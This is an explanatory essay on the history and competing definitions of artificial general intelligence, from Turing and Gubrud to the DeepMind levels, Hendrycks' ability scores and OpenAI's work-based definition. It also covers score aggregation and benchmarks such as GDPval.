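# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, OpenAI's mission, and the move from "whether" to "when"

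## Where the term came from and what it was meant to separate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which works in only one domain, such as chess. People who use the term disagree about much else, including which tasks count and whether AGI already exists. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the common definition as matching or exceeding human-level ability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, then lists rival definitions based on economically valuable work, profits and world GDP growth. The term dates from 1997, but the ambition to build such a system is about half a century older.

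### The old goal and the turn to single tasks

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the ambition its best-known early form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He judged the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes.

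This game matters to the history of AGI because of its breadth. Turing liked the question-and-answer format because the interrogator could ask about almost any field of human endeavour, and in his sample questions the interrogator asks the same player for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. At the end of the paper he hoped that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he could not decide whether to start with an abstract activity like chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He thought people should try both.

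Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work on the problem for two months. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and small, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They didn't need the word "general" because they already took the subject to be general intelligence.

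Nobody achieved this that summer, and over the following decades most researchers split the problem into parts. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, explains that it is daunting to study machine versions of all the things people do at once, such as cooking, arguing, doing mathematics and enjoying films, so a researcher typically picks one domain. Games were a favourite from the start because fixed rules and a clear winner make progress easy to see. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* now lists that victory as an example of narrow superhuman intelligence.

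Such a system need not be weak to be narrow. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, offers a useful mark of narrowness in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). If the context or task changes a little, a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works well again.

### Two coinages

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud mainly worried that self-replicating molecular factories would let rival states build arsenals in days and so tempt each to strike first. He saw advanced AI as a second route to the same danger. He defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason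 with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

Gubrud's definition follows from his argument that people, rather than materials or technology, limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight. People get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and sometimes refuse to be herded into senseless wars. A machine that could replace them, whether in running a mine or planning a battle, would remove that limit, and manufacturers could copy it without giving each copy a twenty-year education. His test is therefore whether a system can take over the tasks for which an organisation now needs a human brain. Later discussions leave out the military setting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition without the words "industrial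 or military".

Hardly anybody noticed the phrase at the time, and its second inventor had not seen it. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had done a doctorate in mathematics partly to avoid the narrow AI then popular in computer science departments, and that his private name for what he wanted was "real AI". Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of chapters by people who still pursued the old goal. "Real AI" was the working title, but he knew it would annoy people, since narrow AI is also real. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz and used it anyway. (Legg's own paper with Burnell and colleagues puts the suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007; Goertzel remembers 2005 for the book.)

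A community formed around the name. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist, held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel later told Muehlhauser that he realised at the workshop how many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations.

People outside the movement remember the term differently. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal by training machines for single tasks used the term to try to return to it. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, calls it a pejorative. In her view, it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although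 much of the supposedly wasted work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field advance. Both accounts can be true, because naming a neglected goal was bound to sound like criticism of the researchers who weren't pursuing it.

Goertzel and Pennachin define the term differently from Gubrud. Their definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. It doesn't compare the system with people or mention jobs. A machine that did all existing work from a fixed stock of skills would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition but would fail Goertzel and Pennachin's outright. The definitions therefore differed from the beginning, before any company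 had a stake in the term, over whether it meant replacing people or learning new things.

### Generality and performance

Much confusion about AGI comes from treating performance and generality as the same measurement. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

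A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Though this sounds as specialised as chess, predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that has acquired these can attempt almost any task a user can put into words. An early chatbot built on such a model would attempt a poem, a tax question and a piece of code, though it might do all three badly.

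Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, another paper from Google DeepMind, turned the distinction into a grading scheme. Performance is the depth of a system's ability on a task, relative to people. Generality is breadth, which they define as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The last few words of that matter. They mean that nobody can state a system's generality without first choosing a level. Take a set of tasks T, and let p(t) be the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on task t. Its generality at level θ is then the fraction of tasks on which it gets that far:

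G(θ) = (number of tasks in T with p(t) ≥ θ) / (number of tasks in T)

G(θ) never rises as θ increases. Suppose a system outperforms 10 per cent of people on ninety tasks out of a hundred, half of people on sixty, and 99 per cent of people on five. Observers could call it either broad or specialised from the same results, depending on which θ they use. G(θ) also doesn't show which tasks the system is weak at. Real systems tend to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a profile many writers call "jagged".

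AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults and "narrow" means that the skill covers one domain. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, they object that sorting all systems into "narrow" or "general" is too crude, and they propose five degrees of generality instead. Their objection seems right, and Goertzel had already conceded in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that the word "general" is problematic because no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. Even people are not, since a strong chess player may be hopeless at tennis.

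Everyday usage has drifted from the term's original meaning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or AI far beyond the best humans, which is a claim about performance. He said others use the term for different ideas, such as a machine being conscious or having a soul.

### Minds, bodies and "strong AI"

Neither of the term's inventors meant consciousness. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be "conscious" or modelled on the human brain, so long as they could do the work. Turing had earlier responded to a lecture by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not grant that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person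 thinks is to be that person. In practice, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone has to solve the mystery before asking what a machine can do. Most later definitions of AGI also concern what a system can accomplish, not whether it feels anything.

This is also why Goertzel passed over "strong AI", a phrase that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using for roughly the same goal. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed to Goertzel an insult to programs such as Deep Blue, a strong chess player. A more serious problem was that the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase for the view, which he attacked, that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. *Learning to Play* notes that some researchers use "strong AI" to mean AGI and others use it for machines that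 experience consciousness.

Turing deliberately excluded physical ability from his test. Using typed messages drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. Others included physical tasks. Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, predicted in 1970 a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and Gubrud's list of tasks includes piloting an airplane. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Unlike the separation from consciousness, which was a matter of principle, the separation from bodies was at least partly a retreat from a hard problem,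 so including physical work in the definition again is not a misuse of the term.

### What a definition has to settle

An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps to complete a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Fortune (2026) describes a benchmark for agents, ARC-AGI-3, which places them in unfamiliar interactive environments where they have to work out the goal themselves.

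Test scores alone do not settle whether a system is AGI. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. To settle such a dispute, a definition has to specify which tasks a system must do, compared with which people, how reliably, and with how much help.

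Whether a system counts as general depends mostly on which tasks it is tested on, and authors often leave that choice open. Scientific American observed that the 2023 DeepMind scheme did not specify the tasks for grading a system, or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. Burnell and colleagues have since proposed tests of ten mental faculties, while Gubrud would have tested whether the machine could run a factory.

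The choice of comparison group can move the bar just as much. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 scheme uses percentiles of skilled adults. The median adult in the representative sample can't translate Finnish into Korean, while the median adult skilled at that task is a working translator.

Reliability matters because the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, finishes a hundred-step task about 37 per cent of the time. A system will meet a definition that requires only that it *can* do something years before it meets one that requires it to succeed every time.

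AI models get help from both software and people. Developers surround a model with a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and sometimes other models to call on, and the same model scores differently in different harnesses. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would also give the human comparison group the same access to external tools. As for help from people, a model that completes a month-long project because an engineer corrects it every hour has done less than one that completes it alone. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance and generality, and define it as how far a system works towards a goal without such direction.

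## The view that AGI means matching people across mental abilities

The best reason to define AGI by comparison with people is that they are the only example of general intelligence available to study. Psychologists have spent over a century building tests that separate one mental ability from another, so researchers who take this view already have questions to use and human results to compare against. The definition also separates intelligence from commercial success. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. Testing each ability separately shows where a system is weak. A memory test would reveal that a firm's AI forgets every customer overnight, which the firm's accounts would not show if it still made money by paying staff to remind the AI each morning.

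### Levels instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions, from Turing's game to OpenAI's, and drew six principles from them. They say a definition should focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and should consider both performance and generality. It should not require physical tasks, though physical skill counts as extra generality. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if they are awkward to score. A system's abilities should count even if nobody has put it to use, because otherwise a new law could postpone AGI without any change in the machine. Finally, a definition should mark stages along the way, as the car industry's levels of driving automation do.

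They do require metacognition, meaning the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. An AGI must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask a person for help, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every use.

The result is a grid. The examples are their own rough placements, which they first made in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
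| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
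| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. Some claims about AGI seem to contradict each other because they refer to different levels. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, they were in effect describing level 1. Morris and colleagues think that OpenAI's definition, which is about replacing labour, is closer to level 4, and that most of the others fit level 2.

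Level 2 is much harder to reach than its name, "Competent," suggests. Since the percentiles refer to skilled adults, a Competent AGI would have to match the median accountant at accounting, the median programmer at programming, and so on for most cognitive work. No person can do that, so Level 2 is a higher standard than matching a human being.

The scheme doesn't set the share of tasks that a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100, because people's abilities are also uneven and nobody doubts their general intelligence. They want a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives them credit for using levels, which make it harder to shift a single threshold, but notes that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Those choices remain tied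 to Google DeepMind, which builds systems that the scheme would grade.

The separate scale for autonomy also runs from 0 to 5. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4, AI is a tool (a grammar checker), a consultant (summarising documents on request), a collaborator (a chess program that trains with its user), and an expert that leads the work while people give guidance. At level 5, it is an agent that works alone. Greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people don't have to use them. A driving instructor may want a car with no automation, however good automation has become, and a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant. Separating ability from autonomy makes sense for safety, because much of the danger depends on how much people hand over to the AI. But it also means that a system could qualify as AGI even if a person had to set up each task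 for it, which some other definitions would not allow.

### Ten abilities from human testing

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure AGI numerically. The group of 33 includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory they use. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of mental ability. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most of the major individual intelligence tests now draw on.

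That theory comes from factor analysis. Researchers give many people many tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember word lists well, one underlying ability probably contributes to both. Decades of these studies produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and treated a total of 100 as AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

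| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a dropped bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
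| Long-term memory storage | recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the gains were uneven. Ten of the thirty extra points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but still none for storing new memories, and it still invented facts often enough to get no credit for accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Both models are old now, so the table is more useful for showing what an uneven profile looks like than for judging the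 best current models.

The standard is harder for a person to meet than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined expertise of all educated adults, which avoids the comparison implied by the DeepMind levels, with a composite person who has the skills of both an accountant and a programmer. But they concede that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested area, rather than an ordinary graduate. Many well-educated adults would fall short of the AGI standard on their sample questions, which include the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and the aims of the Congress of Vienna.

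The weights are also debatable. Weighting the ten abilities equally is at least simple, but the weights within each ability have odd results. Planning is worth one point and a natural, responsive speaking voice is worth three, so a developer could raise a model's score more by improving how it talks than by teaching it to plan. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings would be reasonable.

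They also specified tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. This lets anyone test a system by hand with the best material available, and developers cannot simply train a model on the answers. However, two careful graders may give the same model different total scores.

### What an average can hide

Suppose one system, the even system, scores 80 out of 100 on each of ten abilities, and another, the gapped system, scores 100 on eight of them and 0 on the other two. Combining the scores by average, geometric mean or minimum gives quite different results. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a very low score lowers it much more than it lowers the average. A third row shows the gapped system with its two zeros raised to 10.

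| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: ten scores of 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Gapped: eight 100s, two 0s | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched: eight 100s, two 10s | 82 | 63 | 10 |

The even and gapped systems are equally close to AGI if their scores are averaged, because strength in one ability makes up for the absence of another. If the minimum is used instead, the gapped system scores 0, and improving its eight good abilities can't change that. The geometric mean falls between these two measures. It is also 0 for a system that lacks an ability altogether, but a small improvement in the missing abilities can raise it a lot. Raising the gapped system's two missing abilities from 0 to 10 moves its total from 0 to 63.

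*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this to the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and nothing in the fifth, culture. Its average there is 80, and the paper gives its geometric mean as 6.3. Strictly, the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 gives 6.3, while replacing it with 1, which seems just as defensible, gives 40. The geometric mean lowers the overall score when there are gaps, as it should, but for complete gaps the size of the reduction depends on an arbitrary choice.

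Which formula is right depends on how many abilities real tasks need. Suppose each score is a percentage chance of success, and a task needs several different abilities, picked at random, and fails if any one of them fails. Both systems succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that need one ability. When tasks need three, the even system succeeds 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and the gapped one 47 per cent, which is the chance that a task needs neither of its two missing abilities. With five abilities the figures are 33 and 22 per cent, and with all ten they are 11 per cent and zero. The average is therefore a fair summary only if each task needs a single ability, and most tasks need more than one.

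This calculation also shows that the even system isn't as good as it looks. It might fail at any task, though a second attempt will often succeed. The gapped system will always fail at certain tasks, but its users can learn which ones and do those themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic-style model of uneven AI, argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where its errors lie. A gapped system with well-known gaps could therefore be the better tool of the two, even though it is further from AGI.

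Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can mislead. In their example, a system scores 90 despite a zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument for judging a system by its lowest score, although their total is a sum.

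It is harder to decide whether a workaround fills a gap in a model's abilities. Developers let a model read an enormous amount of text at once so that it can look back over earlier work it would otherwise have forgotten, and they connect it to a search engine to make up for its patchy recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say that they create a brittle illusion of generality. But under Morris and colleagues' rule about ignoring inner processes, a system that reliably knows on Friday what a client told it on Monday does remember, whether it stored the fact in its network or in a text file. That rule seems right, but Hendrycks and colleagues still have a good reply that depends only on results. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down when a task builds up days or weeks of context. If so, a test with a delay of several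 weeks will expose the problem without anyone having to decide what counts as real memory.

### Whether human tests fit machines

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose scoring a system separately on ten mental faculties instead of giving it a single total. Eight are basic (perception, generation of speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning), and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private and having an outside party check them. They would then give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

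They judge such a profile by its lowest scores. A system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that result.

This deals with the hidden gap, but it is an odd standard for human-level ability because very few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be. They are related, so the true share is larger. It would be one in eleven if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve. Burnell and colleagues write that lagging behind people in one or more faculties would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence,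 but by that reasoning most people can't match it either. A lower floor, such as the tenth percentile in every faculty, would still catch a disabling gap without requiring a machine to meet a standard that nearly everyone fails.

A deeper worry is that psychology's theories of intelligence may not apply to machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones, and psychologists call whatever the tests share *g*, for general intelligence. A short test can therefore help predict how someone will do on tasks it doesn't include. Somebody who does well on vocabulary and number puzzles, for example, will probably cope with an unfamiliar form or a bus timetable. We can't assume the same of a machine that learned in a completely different way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued over general intelligence largely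 without consulting this literature. Hendrycks and colleagues did consult it, but the theory they took from it describes how abilities vary among people.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some human faculties probably won't matter for machines and that machines will probably have others that people lack. Language models, for instance, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no person can do. The paper proposes that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye. It also drops the division between short-term and long-term memory, because that division describes human brains, and proposes measuring only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give 20 of their 100 points to long-term memory and 10 to working memory.

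Nobody has yet run the full DeepMind programme. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe imaginary systems, because there are hardly any good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When they released the framework, they also announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses other scales to estimate real profiles for several AI systems, covering eight groups of abilities. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models scored highest overall. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning of actions and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were among the weakest. The systems differed in overall level, but their profiles had much the same shape. So there may be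 something like a *g* among AI systems, in that a model better at one thing is usually better at the rest. But the comparison with people still doesn't work, because the shared shape isn't a human one. Infants learn that hidden objects still exist long before they know many facts.

### Questions that are easy for people

The uneven profile is clearest on tasks that people do almost without thinking. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 questions that need no expertise, only about a fifth of which they publicly released. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

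The test consists of families of similar questions. To start a family, an author wrote a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted it without a calculator or any other aid, and the question was kept only if three of them succeeded. Each kept question has three close variants, which change the names, order or picture but require the same reasoning. Eighteen models, nearly all newer than the questions, each answered every question six times.

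On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would give sixteen correct answers in a row, four for each of the four versions in a family. The five models averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 81 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The worst of the eighteen models, a small and cheap one, scored 19 per cent, although it almost always got at least one of the sixteen answers right.

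The failures don't look like missing abilities, because the models often succeed on other versions of the same task. In most of the families where one of the better models made any mistake, it failed only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and had little trouble with the others. A person who can count mugs in three pictures can generally count them in a fourth. Human testing relies on that consistency, so a handful of questions can show whether somebody has an ability. Testing current models takes many more questions, and a score such as GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for vision is of little use in predicting which pictures it will get wrong.

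An AI judge, itself one of the eighteen models, classed about 73 per cent of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. A second judge put the figure at 72 per cent. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on others. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its sixteen-in-a-row score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

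Human and model accuracy were also negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 kinds of question, so models tended to fail the kinds that people got right most often. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. This is direct evidence against measuring a machine's ability on a scale of difficulty made for humans, although the authors had picked the questions because models failed them, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

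The headline figure also depends on how the questions were selected. They were chosen to expose blind spots, so everyday questions would produce fewer errors. On the questions that were kept, an individual volunteer was right 91 per cent of the time, which is lower than the best models on one try. (In the larger pool of candidate questions, three people out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.) Nobody asked the volunteers for sixteen correct answers in a row. If each person had an independent 91 per cent chance on each question, they would get all four versions right once only about 68 per cent of the time. A careful person would probably do much better, since errors cluster among careless people, but there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent.

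Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. Read strictly, this rule could disqualify a model that outperforms most people at mathematics because it miscounts a few mugs. But they also expect the pass mark to be below 100 per cent, in which case such rare mistakes would hardly count. The model's rating would then depend on the exact percentage, which they leave for others to choose.

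## The view that AGI means doing most economically valuable work

OpenAI defines AGI by paid work rather than by mental abilities. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of its mission, the company describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The idea is older than OpenAI. In a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". An AI would pass if it could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, much as they teach a new employee, rather than a separate machine for each job. OpenAI's definition is also based on paid work, but it requires AI to do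 the work better than people, not just acceptably, and it doesn't mention teaching.

### The case for measuring work

Testing an AI on paid work avoids much of the argument about what intelligence is. A client who commissions a floor plan can decide whether to accept it without having a theory of the mind. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, chose freelance projects for its benchmark partly because they are self-contained and come with a clear brief and a price.

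Wages also provide a way to weight different kinds of work, because they show how much employers will pay for one compared with another. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, had to decide for themselves how many points planning was worth. Paid work is where most people will notice a change from AI. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is no longer "can it think" but "can it hold down a job". A machine could do well on every test of memory and reasoning without affecting anybody's life, but one that could do most jobs would matter to nearly everyone who depends on a wage.

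### What each phrase leaves open

OpenAI gives no threshold for "highly autonomous". On the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues, it might mean level 5, where an agent works alone, or level 4, where people still give guidance. OpenAI's later *built for broad benefit* suggests that people would still choose the goals, since it describes "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for them. But firms pay executives, editors and investors well to decide that, so it is part of the valuable work that AGI is supposed to do better than people.

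The plural "systems" in OpenAI's definition could refer to many copies of one general AI or to a large collection of specialised ones. A radiology program, a tax program and several thousand others might together outperform people at most work, though none of them could do another's job. This wording allows for such a collection, which Nilsson's excludes.

Whether a system "outperforms humans" depends on whether it is compared with trainees, typical workers or the best in the profession, and on whether the comparison is of quality, speed or cost. A system that translates slightly worse than a professional but at a thousandth of the cost would win many customers, but it is unclear whether it would have outperformed the professional. Strictly, outperforming someone means doing better than they do, though the two main tests of AI on paid work both count ties as successes.

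"Economically valuable work" presumably includes physical work, since people do a lot of paid work with their hands and the Charter makes no exception for it. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, treat physical skill as optional.

The word "most" may involve the largest choice, though it looks the simplest, because it needs a unit of measurement. If a town had five occupations and an AI outperformed people at everything bookkeepers and web designers do, but at nothing else, whether it outperformed them at most of the town's work would depend on the unit.

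| Occupation | Distinct tasks | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Total weekly pay | AI outperforms people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 30 | 200 | $20 | $4,000 | yes |
| Web designers | 30 | 100 | $40 | $4,000 | yes |
| Lawyers | 20 | 150 | $80 | $12,000 | no |
| Cleaners | 10 | 400 | $15 | $6,000 | no |
| Electricians | 20 | 150 | $40 | $6,000 | no |

The AI's share of the town's work depends on the unit and on whether the cleaners and electricians count.

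| Unit | All five occupations | Desk work only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 55%: AGI | 75%: AGI |
| Hours | 30%: not AGI | 67%: AGI |
| Wages | 25%: not AGI | 40%: not AGI |

Now suppose the AI improves until it outperforms the lawyers too, making it better than people at all the desk work in town. Across all five occupations, it now does 62.5 per cent of the work by wages but only 45 per cent by hours. Somebody who counts wages would say AGI has arrived, while others who count hours would say it can't arrive without better robots.

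### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI has tried to measure something close to its own definition of AGI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output and picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. An occupation counted as mainly digital if an OpenAI model classed at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

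Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. Experts need about seven hours per task on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's product with an AI's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess. Grok's output, for example, occasionally included its name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Graders rated its work as good as the human's or better 47.6 per cent of the time.

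This does not mean that AI could do nearly half of those occupations. The tasks came with all the necessary background, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less of it. The test also left out work that depends on private information, proprietary software or talking to colleagues. Somebody still had to tell good output from bad, which isn't easy when professional graders agree with each other only 71 per cent of the time.

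Even so, an AI with that success rate could be very useful. Suppose a professional lets the AI try a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. With a 47.6 per cent success rate, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours. That saves a third of the professional's time, even though the AI is nowhere near "highly autonomous".

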